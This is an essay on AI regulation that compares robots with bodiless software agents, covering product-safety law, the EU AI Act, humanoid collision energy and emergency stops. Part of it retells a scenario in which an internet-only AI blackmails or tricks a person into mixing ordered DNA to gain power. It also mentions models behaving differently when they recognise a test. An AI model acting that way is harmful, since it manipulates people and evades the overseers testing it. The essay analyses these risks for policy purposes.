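# Robots, software and AI risk: does a physical body still matter for regulation?

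## What counts as a robot, and how law came to treat it apart from software

Most legal systems regulate machines and software separately. Machines that move fall under product-safety law, which sets rules that a product must meet before and after sale. Authorities enforce these rules through testing, market checks and recalls. Contract, consumer and data-protection law have mostly governed software, and since 2024 the European Union has also had the AI Act, a statute written specifically for artificial intelligence. The separation caused little trouble while robots repeated fixed motions inside safety fences and programs displayed words and numbers on screens, but AI developers now sell models that can control a robot or produce text.

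Suppose a retailer uses two products built on the same general-purpose AI model. One is a robot that lifts boxes from warehouse shelves, and the other is a software agent that buys the boxes using a browser and a payment card. Before selling the robot in the European Union, its maker must show that it meets the legal safety requirements for machinery. The agent's supplier has no comparable requirement to meet, although a bad order, such as the wrong solvent sent to the wrong loading bay, could also hurt someone. Why should the law treat the two products differently?

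Google's products already come close to this case. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) presents a version of Google's Gemini model that plans tasks for robots. In November 2026 Google made another product, Gemini Tasks, free in six countries. It telephones businesses, books appointments and makes purchases (Steele, 2026, *Gemini can now handle task requests for free*). According to Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026), the update uses a model called Gemini 4 Hydrogen, so the robot planner and the shopping assistant run on related but separate models. Hobbyists have removed even that separation. Chain of Thought's *Can a language model actually control a robot?* (2026) relays an account by Paige Bailey of Google DeepMind of a 3D-printable robot dog that takes spoken instructions through Gemini's APIs, which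 let one program send instructions to another program or service.

### Robots, embodied AI and agents

*Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), is the usual reference for the word "robot". It defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that moves about, handles objects or positions them. Autonomy here means performing intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention. "Actuated" means that the machine has actuators, which are parts that turn a command into movement, heat or force, such as a motor or a valve. ISO's entry for robot actuators is narrower and covers only motion. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) uses the same vocabulary when its members count the world's industrial robots.

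Two details of the ISO definition matter for the law. First, a robot includes its control system, so the software that steers a robot's arm is part of the robot. Second, a robot needs autonomy as well as a body, so a manipulator that a person steers remotely is only a "robotic device".

A robot doesn't need much intelligence to meet the definition, and most have had little. Barfield (2020), in *Embodiment and Algorithms for Human–Robot Interaction*, points out that industrial robots typically repeat the same motions in closed environments, so they don't need advanced AI. Barfield reserved the term "embodied AI" for newer machines that adapt to their work and function among people. The term now means an AI system that senses and acts through a physical machine it controls, such as a robot or a driverless car. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, describe it as the overlap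 between classical robots and AI agents, and admit that the term is partly a marketing technique.

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a payment card or another program. As Barfield observes, a software agent can exist purely in a virtual world or be part of the software that controls a machine, so a single system can be both an agent and a robot's controller.

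### Four routes from an output to a physical effect

A model by itself produces only data, either text or numbers that stand for commands. Someone or something else has to turn the data into heat, motion or a chemical reaction, and this happens in four main ways.

The most familiar route is through the system's own body. Gemini Robotics ER 2 takes in a video feed, breaks a request into steps and calls software tools to carry them out. One of those tools may be a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into movement commands. The robot's controller then passes the commands to the motors. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced a new vision-language-action model from Google DeepMind on November 10. Hansen and Xu describe a demonstration in which Gemini Robotics ER 2 called the navigation and arm APIs of Spot, a Boston Dynamics robot, and Spot fetched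 a popcorn snack. Gemini Robotics ER 2 can also call Google Search, and a web search differs from a step across the room in the equipment that carries out the tool call.

An AI agent can have physical effects through a connected device that is someone else's product, such as a door lock, a heating system or a waterworks pump. The agent sends a command through the device's API, and the device's own controller operates the actuator. Newsroom America reports that Josh Woodward, a Google vice president, had Gemini investigate an unexpected $389 electricity bill. Gemini traced it to a heat pump that was switching on at around 4 p.m., during peak pricing. Gemini only diagnosed the problem, but if it had also had permission to change the pump's schedule, a request typed in a chat window could have controlled a compressor outside the house without a robot being involved.

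An agent can also get a person to do the work. Woodward asked Gemini to book a service for the family minivan, and it rang two dealerships at once, waited on hold and made an appointment in under five minutes. The mechanic who services the van is a human proxy, meaning a person who carries out a physical task at an AI agent's request, knowingly or not. The dealership knew because Gemini disclosed at the start of the call that it was an AI, but other agents may not disclose this. The website RentAHuman lets agents hire people for errands. The safeguards that Steele lists for Gemini Tasks are a budget, human approval before it gives out payment or private account details, and a record of receipts. They protect the user's money and data, but don't address the physical work that the other person is asked to do.

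The last route is a contract with a cloud laboratory, an automated laboratory that carries out experiments sent to it over the internet. The agent writes a protocol that specifies liquids, volumes, temperatures and times, and submits it with payment. The laboratory's software translates the protocol into instructions for pipetting robots and incubators, then returns measurements that the agent can use to design the next experiment. The robots belong to the laboratory, and neither the agent's developer nor its user goes near them.

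Each of these chains ends with an actuator or a person who carries out the physical step, but responsibility for that step varies. A robot's maker usually sells the body and its controls as one package, so an inspector knows which company to go to. On the other routes, the developer, the user and the owner of the device or laboratory each control one part, and the combination can cause harm even when no single part has anything wrong with it.

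### How machine law and software law grew apart

Machine law began with factory injuries. Britain's Factory Act of 1844 made mill owners fence dangerous machinery, and later laws in many countries followed the same pattern. The hazard was easy to see, the victim was usually a worker standing next to it, and the remedy was a mechanical device such as a guard, an interlock or an emergency stop. When robots entered factories, the law treated them as another dangerous machine. According to Barfield, Weng and Pagallo's *Introduction to the Law, Policy, and Regulation for Human–Robot Interaction*, the world's factories have more than three million industrial robots. IFR lists the two-part ISO 10218 and ISO/TS 15066 as the main safety standards for these robots, and ISO 13482 as the standard for service robots outside industry.

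Software, by contrast, reached the courts as information (like a book) or as a service (like advice). A 1991 case about a book shows the reasoning. Two people in the United States needed liver transplants after they relied on a reference book to pick mushrooms and ate poisonous ones. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons*, a federal appeals court refused to hold the publisher liable under product liability law, because that law covers tangible things and not the ideas in a book. The judges said it might still apply to software that fails to do what its designers intended. The law was also unclear in Europe, where the 1985 product liability directive covered movable things and electricity. Lawyers argued over whether that included software until a 2024 replacement expressly named it.

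The arrangement worked well enough for decades. People mostly lost money or data when a program on an office computer was faulty, and the law treated a faulty program inside a machine as a fault in the machine.

By the 2010s some legislators thought robots had outgrown it. The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a resolution of February 16 that year, was an early attempt at law specific to robots. Its reasoning started from liability: the more autonomous a robot is, the less it resembles a simple tool in the hands of its maker or owner, and the harder it becomes to identify who should pay for the damage. The Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to define a "smart robot" by these features:

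- autonomy, gained through sensors or by exchanging data with its environment
- learning from experience, as an optional criterion
- "at least a minor physical support"
- adaptation of its behaviour to the environment
- absence of life in the biological sense

The resolution also called for a register of advanced robots where specific categories needed one, and for advanced robots to carry a "black box" that records their operations and the logic behind their decisions. It called on the Commission to consider a European agency for robotics and AI. The resolution set off a debate over whether robots might become legal persons. Barfield and colleagues note that they cannot under current law.

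The physical-support criterion fitted the Parliament's own concerns poorly. The resolution warns that traditional contract rules do not work for machines designed to choose their counterparts, negotiate terms and conclude contracts, but purchasing software can do all of this from a server. The resolution was not binding, because the Parliament can only ask the Commission to propose legislation. The Commission never produced a robot statute and instead proposed the AI Act in 2021.

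### The tools of product-safety law and of AI law

Product-safety law applies to products as they go to market. European legislation sets general safety requirements, such as that a machine must not crush or trap people and that its controls must fail safely. Harmonised standards, which are European technical standards, supply the engineering detail, and makers who follow them are presumed to comply with the law. The maker, or for some products an outside body, then checks the product against the requirements in a procedure called conformity assessment. After sale, authorities inspect products on the market and can order a withdrawal or a recall. The retailer's warehouse robot goes through all of this under machinery legislation, whose relation to the AI Act EU lawmakers changed in 2026. The method suits a product with a maker, a model number and a stable design better than it suits an AI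 model on a distant server, which its developer can alter overnight for every customer.

AI-specific law attaches duties to uses and to models. The AI Act bans a few practices and places its heaviest remaining duties on high-risk AI systems. A system can be high-risk because it is itself a product under certain safety laws, or because it is a safety component of one, meaning a part, which may be software, whose purpose is to prevent or reduce danger to people or property. It can also be high-risk because its use is on a list that includes recruitment and credit scoring. Lighter transparency duties cover some other systems, such as those that talk to people. A separate chapter puts duties on the developers of general-purpose models, whatever anyone later builds with them. These developers must produce technical documentation, except for some open models, and those with the most capable models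 must also assess risks and report incidents.

Whether something has a physical body does not affect whether it counts as an AI system under the Act. Article 3(1) covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that "can influence physical or virtual environments". The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) give a robot arm as an example of the physical side, and digital spaces, data flows and software ecosystems as examples of the virtual. The Commission reads "machine-based" as referring to the processors, memory and code on which any AI system runs, not to industrial machinery. So the warehouse robot's AI and the purchasing agent both fall within the definition. According to the Commission, however, the vast majority of AI systems face no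 regulatory requirements under the Act.

### Two questions and three views

Disputes about robots and software often treat two questions as one. The factual question is whether a body changes the hazard, which engineers and accident investigators can study. The legal question is whether the presence of a body is a good basis for deciding which rules apply. That depends on what inspectors can check, who can comply, and which dangerous cases would be misclassified.

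Even if physical bodies make AI more dangerous, the law need not treat robots as a separate category. Perlo and colleagues write that embodied systems can "hit, cut, bump, maim, attack", and nobody doubts that a heavy robot arm can break a bone. A legislature that accepts this could pass a robot statute, write one rule for every AI system whose outputs can injure people, or decide that machinery law already covers the arm. Lawmakers might also keep the category even if bodies made no difference to the danger, because robots are easy to recognise and their makers are easy to locate. Perlo and colleagues grant that many risks of embodied AI extend those of virtual AI. They maintain that virtual systems can do harm, "but not directly in the physical world". Much of the disagreement is about how much "directly" should matter in law when a software agent can unlock a door or hire a courier.

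There are three competing views on how to regulate robots. On the separate-rules view, a physical body creates hazards that need rules written for robots. Perlo and colleagues, who recommend mandatory testing and certification for embodied AI, hold a view close to this one. On the effects view, rules should depend on what a system can do or cause, whether or not it has a body. On the sector view, AI in machines should be governed by existing product-safety law, updated for AI.

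## The case that a physical body changes the risk

The argument for separate robot rules starts from a robot's ability to injure someone directly. Legal scholars were making this argument before language models could control machines. Calo's *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015) compared robots with the internet and identified three features that would cause problems in court: embodiment, emergence and social valence.

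A physical body matters because American courts and lawmakers had limited the software industry's liability. When a program lost a customer's data, courts applied the economic loss doctrine, which bars many negligence claims for purely financial loss. In 1996 Congress shielded websites from liability for what their users post. But the economic loss doctrine doesn't cover bodily injury, and courts had already let people sue when faulty software injured them. Calo expected the old compromises to stop working once the same kind of code, written by many people and impossible to test completely, could move heavy objects.

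Emergence means useful behaviour that a system's designers didn't anticipate. It is awkward for negligence law, which asks what a defendant could have foreseen. Calo gives the example of a hospital patient hurt while unconscious, who can sometimes sue without proving exactly who was careless if the defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury. If several robotic systems took part in the diagnosis and treatment, the patient may be unable to show that anyone had such control.

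People tend to treat a robot as something between a tool and a living thing, a tendency called social valence. Soldiers, for example, have put themselves in danger to save robots in the field.

Calo's article also contains the beginnings of an objection. One of its examples of emergence is a program with no body that bought random items on Amazon. Calo also treats "acting" as a matter of degree, using the example of a room with sensors, speakers, a projected human figure and a line of credit for ordering takeaway food. Calo writes that only "a somewhat arbitrary purism" would lead anyone to deny that the room acts on the world. Without the projector, the room would be much like a software shopping agent.

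Ten years later Perlo and colleagues drew up a catalogue of 12 risks from embodied AI, in four groups:

- physical: deliberate harm and accidents
- informational: loss of privacy, and misinformation
- economic: job loss, inequality and concentration of power
- social: bias, unclear liability, lack of trust, attachment to machines, and upheaval in society at large

The case for separate rules is strongest where the body itself does the damage, and engineers can put numbers on that.

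### How hard a humanoid hits

ISO/TS 15066, a safety specification for robots that work beside people, limits how hard a robot may press or strike each part of the body. The limits come from a study in which researchers at the University of Mainz pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when the pressure began to hurt (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026, *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*). The specification allows at least twice as much force for contact that lasts less than half a second as for longer contact. The 2025 revision of the main industrial robot standard includes the same limits.

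The specification treats flesh as a spring to convert a force limit into an energy limit. A spring of stiffness k under force F stores energy F²/2k. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) reproduces the chest values as a force of 140 newtons, a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre and an effective mass of 40 kg. Doubling the force for a brief impact gives 280²/(2 × 25,000), or about 1.6 joules. A one-kilogram bag of sugar has that much energy after falling 16 centimetres.

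A 70 kg humanoid walking at 1.5 metres per second has a kinetic energy of ½ × 70 × 1.5², or 79 joules. If it hit a person in the chest, the chest would absorb only part of that energy, because the person would be pushed backwards. Zanella and colleagues derive the energy that compresses the body as ½ × [m₁m₂/(m₁ + m₂)] × v², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the robot and the struck body part. With 70 kg for the robot and 40 kg for the chest, the result is 29 joules.

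A fall releases much more energy. If the 70 kg humanoid's centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres, gravity supplies about 550 joules (70 × 9.81 × 0.8).

| Event | Energy (joules) | Multiple of the chest limit |
|---|---|---|
| Brief contact at the limit | 1.6 | 1 |
| 42 kg humanoid walks into a chest at 1.5 m/s | 23 | 15 |
| 70 kg humanoid walks into a chest at 1.5 m/s | 29 | 18 |
| 70 kg humanoid falls (total energy released) | 550 | 350 |

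The 42 kg robot is the PM01, a real 1.38-metre robot described in *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026). Cutting a robot's speed reduces its kinetic energy more than cutting its weight by the same proportion, because energy rises with the square of speed. The 70 kg humanoid would have to slow to about 0.35 metres per second, a quarter of its walking pace, to stay within the limit.

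These figures treat the robot as a single rigid mass, but an arm that brushes past someone puts much less weight behind the contact. Only part of the energy of a fall would reach a person underneath, although a twentieth of it would roughly match the walking collision. Most importantly, the limits mark the onset of pain, not serious injury. A 70 kg person walking at the same speed has the same energy as the robot, and people who bump into each other in corridors usually keep walking. Better injury data would help, but *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database* (2026) reports that energy thresholds for contact with robots remain scarce. Much of the existing data comes from car crashes and concerns the head, neck and chest, while robots are more likely to hurt hands and fingers.

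A robot can also do damage while barely moving. PM01's weaker motors produce a peak torque of 50 newton-metres, enough to press with about 170 newtons at a point 30 centimetres from the joint. That exceeds the 140-newton limit for sustained pressure on the chest.

Makers of wheeled warehouse robots manage the physical risk mainly by keeping people away from the machines, which slow or stop when someone comes near. The roboticist Melonee Wise points out in Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* that this doesn't suit a humanoid, because its value lies in going out and touching things.

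### Stopping a machine that has to balance

An emergency stop on a fixed robot arm can cut the power, and the arm comes to rest and stays there without software to keep it safe. A two-legged robot stays upright only because its controller keeps adjusting its joints and placing its feet, so cutting the power while it walks makes it fall. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) call this the "fail-passive gap" in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*.

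The researchers, who work at Siemens, located the gap by building an ordinary industrial safety system around a Unitree G1 humanoid. Light beams detected anyone who entered the work area, a safety controller issued a stop command, and a wireless link carried it to the robot. Engineers know how to certify each of those steps. In a comparable Siemens system for ordinary machines, they can also certify the final step of stopping the machine, where two switches disconnect the motors with an estimated 1.45 dangerous failures per billion hours. Nobody has such an estimate for the humanoid's balancing software.

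Once the G1 received the command, it took between 0.3 and 1.0 seconds to stand still. Ding and colleagues put the worst case for the whole chain at about 1.1 seconds. The relevant standard assumes that a person walks towards a machine at 1.6 metres per second, so the person could cover 1.76 metres before the robot stopped, which is more than the 1.5-metre length of the test area's shorter side. The team also cut the robot's communications in 12 trials, and each time it reached a stable stand without falling. This result is encouraging, but 12 trials are far too few to establish a failure rate.

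A robot with one foot in the air usually has to finish the step before it can stand still, and stopping too abruptly can make it fall. Researchers are therefore training software to judge whether a safe stop is still possible. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes one such monitor, which its developers ran on a real G1. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) describes software that also chooses between stopping upright and falling in a controlled way, which is sometimes safer. In simulation, it stopped the robot successfully from 96.4% of 179,650 starting positions unlike those in its training and failed from the other 6,500 or so.

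*SafeFall* (2025) reports that controlled falling cut peak contact force by 68.3% across more than 5,000 simulated falls. But this was the force between the robot and the floor, and the aim was to protect the robot. The result doesn't establish that controlled falling would protect a person underneath.

All this complicates a proposal by Fazl Barez, one of Perlo's co-authors. Barez's *AI robots can go rogue* calls for safety layers that don't depend on the AI being right, including a physical emergency brake. A fixed arm can have such a brake, but a humanoid's brake needs working balance software. That software can at least be separate from the AI that plans the robot's tasks.

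Stopping a computer program is easier than stopping a robot, because the operating system can end it without anything falling over. However, a payment the program has sent stays sent, and a pump it controls may stay at its last setting. Stopping many robots at once is harder than stopping one, according to Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, founders of the research group Convergent Robotics. Someone may have to visit warehouses, hospitals and homes to switch the robots off. Keeping them permanently online would make remote shutdown possible but would also give attackers a way in.

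The emergency-stop problem is a strong argument for rules about machines that balance, a much smaller group than machines with bodies. IEEE (2025), an engineers' professional body, found that most existing robot standards assume fixed or statically stable machines. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, meant for factories, is still a committee draft. Drones pose a similar problem because they can't just switch off in the air. Perlo and colleagues note that British rules require drones to be able to return safely to the ground when a system fails.

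### Errors that nobody can catch or undo

Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, an essay from Google DeepMind, show how quickly small error rates add up. A robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time will make 100 mistakes a day. To make only one mistake a day, it would have to act as intended 99.99% of the time, and to make only one a year, about 99.99997% of the time.

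The problem grows with the number of robots. Rachman and colleagues put the number of industrial robots in use at around 5 million. Makers shipped about 2,500 humanoids in 2024, and a market forecast puts 2026 shipments at around 82,000. If all 82,000 worked at the 99% rate, together they would make 8.2 million mistakes a day.

Most such mistakes would be minor, such as a dropped sock. The multiplication also applies to a software agent that makes 10,000 purchases. But a body makes the worst mistakes more harmful and leaves people less time to catch them. A person who spent five seconds checking each of the robot's 10,000 movements would need almost 14 hours a day. A supplier can make a shopping agent wait for approval before it pays, but a robot that has begun to lose its grip on a pan of boiling water can't wait for approval. Perlo and colleagues see a conflict here with EU data-protection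 law, which gives people a right to human intervention in some automated decisions. They ask how anyone could exercise that right during a physical encounter.

Robots and trading software can both act too fast for human review. But stock exchanges can suspend trading and sometimes cancel trades afterwards, while a robot's collision can't be undone.

Alt and colleagues regard this irreversibility as the most dangerous property of physical AI. They add that existing safety standards cover only immediate harm on impact. A robot that hands a knife to a toddler could satisfy every force limit in ISO/TS 15066. The example shows that contact limits aren't enough for robots that choose what to do. It is weaker as an argument about bodies, because a voice assistant that told the child where to find the knife would create much the same danger. Software can also do permanent harm, since nobody can make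 leaked medical records secret again. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to treat serious injury severely, whether a robot or a program causes it.

A physical body makes a clearer difference in testing. Developers train robots partly in simulators, where practice is cheap and nobody gets hurt. A simulator only approximates friction, weight and light, so a robot can succeed there and fail in a real kitchen. Perlo and colleagues call this the "reality gap". It is a problem for inspectors because they can't ethically test the worst cases on real people. Alt and colleagues also expect advanced models to recognise simulated surroundings and behave differently in them. Software agents are easier to test in one way, because testers can build a very close copy of a website or a payment system, though not of the people who use it.

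Accident records would be stronger evidence than simulations. Perlo and colleagues cite reports that industrial injuries rose after companies introduced AI-controlled robots, but the rise doesn't show what caused the injuries. Robots may have struck workers, or workers may have been hurt because the robots made everyone work faster. Experiments in which general AI models control robots, described later, are more direct evidence.

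### Bystanders, moving cameras and attachment

A pedestrian hasn't agreed to any risk from a delivery robot on the pavement, whereas someone who gives a shopping agent a bank card has accepted some. Drone law already makes this distinction. Perlo and colleagues note that European authorities often rely on pilots to declare that they won't fly over groups of "uninvolved" people. The argument is sound for machines in public places, but it doesn't apply to an industrial arm behind a fence, which has no bystanders. A company's software can also affect people who didn't choose it, such as job applicants it rejects.

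Robots also collect information as they move. A camera on a wall records one room, while a household robot can carry cameras, microphones and touch sensors into every room it cleans. Perlo and colleagues ask how a visitor, or a passer-by in the street, could opt out of the recording or even find out who holds it. A robot goes where its task leads, whereas a phone, which also brings a camera and microphone into the bedroom, goes where its owner carries it. Calo adds that a robot in the home can intrude on people's privacy merely by making them feel watched, even if it records nothing, and data-protection rules miss this harm. A modest version of this argument supports extra duties for machines that move around private places, on top of the data-protection rules that cover every device.

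The evidence on attachment is more mixed. Calo cites experiments by the psychologist Peter Kahn and colleagues in which people attributed mental states to robots and found it hard to cause the robots discomfort. In a Stanford study, people who worked through a robot shared more of the blame and praise with it when it looked more human. Perlo and colleagues worry that people will fall in love with robots and suffer when a company alters them or resets their memories. But they also say users already become dependent on conversational AI, which has no body, though a body may amplify the effect. Early psychology experiments found that people give social roles even to simple shapes moving on a page. So a rule about emotional dependence that covered only robots would leave out most of the people now at risk.

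### The gaps in the law and the proposed remedies

Perlo and colleagues rated how well policies in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom cover their 12 risks in three related technologies: classic robots, driverless vehicles and virtual agents. For all three, they found a serious lack of rules on job loss, inequality, concentration of power, attachment to machines and the transformation of society. For driverless vehicles, they also found a gap on misinformation. Policies at least partly covered the remaining risks for each technology, including deliberate harm and accidents.

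That result doesn't fit the separate-rules view very well. The empty cells are mostly for economic and social risks that don't need a body, while some law already covers the physical risks. The comparison also has no column for embodied AI, so readers have to infer its coverage from that of related technologies. The rating for virtual agents looks generous because the table gives them at least partial coverage on physical harm, although according to the text they lack rules on such harm.

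The more specific gaps are more persuasive. Driverless cars are relatively easy to certify because they mostly stay on roads. The EU's Machinery Regulation is likewise written for machines that keep to a defined task and space, which are hard to define for a robot sold to do whatever its owner asks. Product-testing laboratories know how to check materials and locks, but Perlo and colleagues think it unrealistic to expect them to evaluate an AI model. There are few agreed safety tests for embodied AI, and it is unclear who should monitor a robot after it is sold. Perlo and colleagues also call the EU's record-keeping rules contradictory because machinery law requires some safety data to be kept for a year and the AI Act requires at least six months, though a company could satisfy both by keeping everything for a year.

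Their main remedy is compulsory certification before a robot goes into public use. Each system would come with a document, known as a model card, that describes its training data, safety test results, protective measures and intended places of use. Governments could then:

- make it illegal to use the robot outside those places
- require it to broadcast its identity, as drones must in the United States
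- audit its maker
- set stricter tests for riskier products, so that a driverless limousine faces more than a toy

Either a national laboratory or private bodies could do the testing. Perlo and colleagues also want robots to carry recorders that save data from the minutes before an accident. On liability, they cite Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, under which a company takes legal responsibility while a car drives itself.

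The proposals partly overlap. Perlo and colleagues warn against reinventing existing policy and want to fill gaps in the rules for robots, vehicles and virtual agents. *Emerging Risks from Embodied AI Require Urgent Policy Action* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of their paper, has a more insistent title but makes the same kind of recommendations. The certification they recommend could be part of machinery law as easily as part of a new robot statute.

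### Slow institutions as the main danger

A newer argument concerns how slowly governments respond to robots, rather than what the robots do. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) divides this delay into three parts. Governments are slow to see where companies use robots and how work changes as a result. Regulators and training systems are then slow to act. Finally, help reaches the affected workers only after the owners of the technology have collected the gains.

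If a warehouse starts using mobile robots to carry goods while people keep picking and packing, the workers' hours and tasks change, but nobody loses a job at first, so employment statistics don't reflect the change. Liu would require large companies to report such changes regularly and would give duties to every firm that controls part of the system, from the model's developer to the warehouse. Crossing certain thresholds would trigger a review, for example if robot hours rose by more than 20% within a year and worker hours on the same tasks fell by more than 10%. Automatic funds would then pay for retraining and wage insurance. Liu offers these thresholds as illustrations, and there is no evidence yet that they are the right ones.

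Safety standards do lag behind the technology, as Sárosi (2025) found in a review of 121 studies, *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*. RAND urges policymakers to act before robots with advanced AI are fully deployed, though it admits that no regulatory option is straightforward. But most of Liu's argument concerns jobs and market power, and office software can also take over tasks without eliminating a job. Liu concedes that there is little data on robots with general AI models. Most of the available figures, such as the 295,045 industrial robots installed in China in 2024, count conventional machines. Even China's 2026 plan for humanoid standards doesn't require regular reports on where the robots are working.

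Physical bodies may give governments more time to respond. A company that wants robots has to buy, certify, install and maintain them, and Liu accepts that this could slow their spread. A software agent can reach millions of users in one update. If slow institutions are the main danger, bodiless systems deserve at least as much attention as robots.

### Which arguments depend on a body

Several of the 12 risks would exist without robots. A chatbot can spread misinformation, and a program can take over an accountant's work or discriminate against a loan applicant. Perlo and colleagues concede the overlap but reply that making language models safe wouldn't be enough, because many risks are "modified, magnified, or made more urgent" in the physical world. That reply is fair for surgery but weaker for misinformation, which does much the same damage whether it comes from a robot or a smart speaker.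 Alt and colleagues, who want dedicated work on physical AI, even say that most of the risks of advanced physical AI are not about immediate physical harm.

The strongest arguments concern force, stopping and testing. Once a machine is moving, it can hurt someone without anyone making a further decision. Some machines become dangerous when they lose power, and inspectors can't recreate the worst accidents with real people. Robots that carry sensors into private places also raise a smaller, separate concern about privacy. These are good reasons for engineering rules that software on a server doesn't need.

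These points don't apply equally to every machine with a body. A 4 kg robot vacuum cleaner moving at 0.3 metres per second has about 0.2 joules of kinetic energy, less than a hundredth of what the walking humanoid would deliver to a person's chest. The vacuum cleaner also stops safely when its battery dies. A rule based on mass, speed, strength and what happens when the power fails would distinguish between the two machines, unlike a rule covering all "robots".

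## The case that the division is out of date

Jack Balkin, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, replied to Calo's article the same year in *The Path of Robotics Law* (Balkin, 2015). He praised Calo's account of robots but rejected its method of identifying a technology's "essential qualities" and then asking how law should respond to them.

Balkin argues that what matters about a technology depends on how people use it, and that uses change. In the 1980s, the essential feature of a mobile phone might have seemed to be making calls away from home, but by 2015 people used their phones mainly for other things. In 1991, anonymity and freedom from national borders might have seemed essential features of the internet. By 1999, it was clearer that governments could control some of the traffic and that users were less anonymous than they had thought, so a statute based on the 1991 features would have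 become outdated.

Balkin applies the same reasoning to bodies. Computers have always had them, and a laptop can break someone's toe if it falls. On this reading, Calo's real concern is that a robot's programming lets it affect its surroundings in harmful ways, and programs can do that through many kinds of equipment. Physical injury stood out to American lawyers because of the liability limits Calo described, and lawyers in a country with different rules might not find robots so novel.

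Many systems also belong to both categories. One of Balkin's examples is a smart home that controls the heating, orders groceries and briefs its owner on the day ahead, so its effects are physical, economic and social. Balkin suggests that people grow attached to software without a body because they have long associated humanity with speech far more than with movement. Balkin also expected the boundary between robots and AI agents to blur, as it has in Gemini Robotics ER 2, which can call either a web search or a robot's arm.

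This is a good case against treating "robot" as a natural category, but legislators can use an artificial category if it picks out the right hazards. A 70 kg machine that falls over when its power fails needs special rules either way. To show that the robot category picks out the wrong hazards, proponents of the effects view need an argument about where physical harm comes from. AI-safety researchers were making such an argument before Calo wrote.

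### Acting without a body

In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the early AI-safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined an AI far more intelligent than people but with only an internet connection. The AI works out how to design proteins and emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make molecules to order. It then pays, blackmails or tricks one person into mixing the vials that arrive by courier. The mixture forms primitive molecular tools, which the AI uses to build better ones. Yudkowsky guessed that the orders and deliveries might take about a week. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) retold the scenario and listed social manipulation and hacking among the abilities that could give such a system power.

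The molecular tools remain speculative, but the mail-order services are real. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* describes custom synthetic DNA as a multi-billion-dollar industry. Much of the argument also survives without a superhuman AI, because an ordinary shopping agent can pay for a delivery. In its modern form it runs as follows:

1. An AI system can buy physical effects, such as deliveries and laboratory experiments, or command them through connected devices.
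2. Copying software costs little. A company that wants a thousand more robots has to build them, while a company that wants a thousand more agents needs only computing time.
3. Copies share the same faults. If one copy confuses two units of measurement, other copies with the same input will probably confuse them too, so many failures can happen together.
4. A body is therefore neither necessary for serious physical harm nor a good sign of where the worst harm lies.

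An agent that can buy and command things doesn't need a body to cause harm. It is harder to say whether having a body is a good sign of the worst harm, because that depends on how often an agent's mistakes hurt someone. A falling humanoid robot can injure only the people within its reach, whereas a contaminated medicine or an infection can harm people far away. But most software errors cause only minor problems, such as a wrong delivery.

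Robots can also share faults. Balkin expected driverless cars to download updates without their owners' knowledge, and a bad update could reach a whole fleet overnight. Shared faults are a reason to regulate widely copied systems, whether or not they have bodies.

### Harm through words

Software can also lead to physical harm without buying anything, if a person acts on what it writes. The University of Washington's *Robotics and the law when software can harm you* (2015) quotes Calo's forecast that internet law would have to deal with "the line between speech and action". The size of this risk depends partly on how well AI can change what people think and do.

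*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of AI persuasion against skilled humans. In four experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations with AI models or human persuaders. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for a median of 14 minutes and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

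| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations.

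AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from volume. The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI models wrote 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to human length and speed, the models lost their lead over the coached debaters. The limits also cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. This supports the effects view, because software can produce claims quickly without a body, and every copy of it has the same ability.

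The fourth experiment tested whether persuasion changes what people do as well as what they think. It gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence. This shows an effect on behaviour, though giving away part of £1 is very different from doing something dangerous.

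When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again in September 2026, a median of ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect any effect on donations after about four and a half months.

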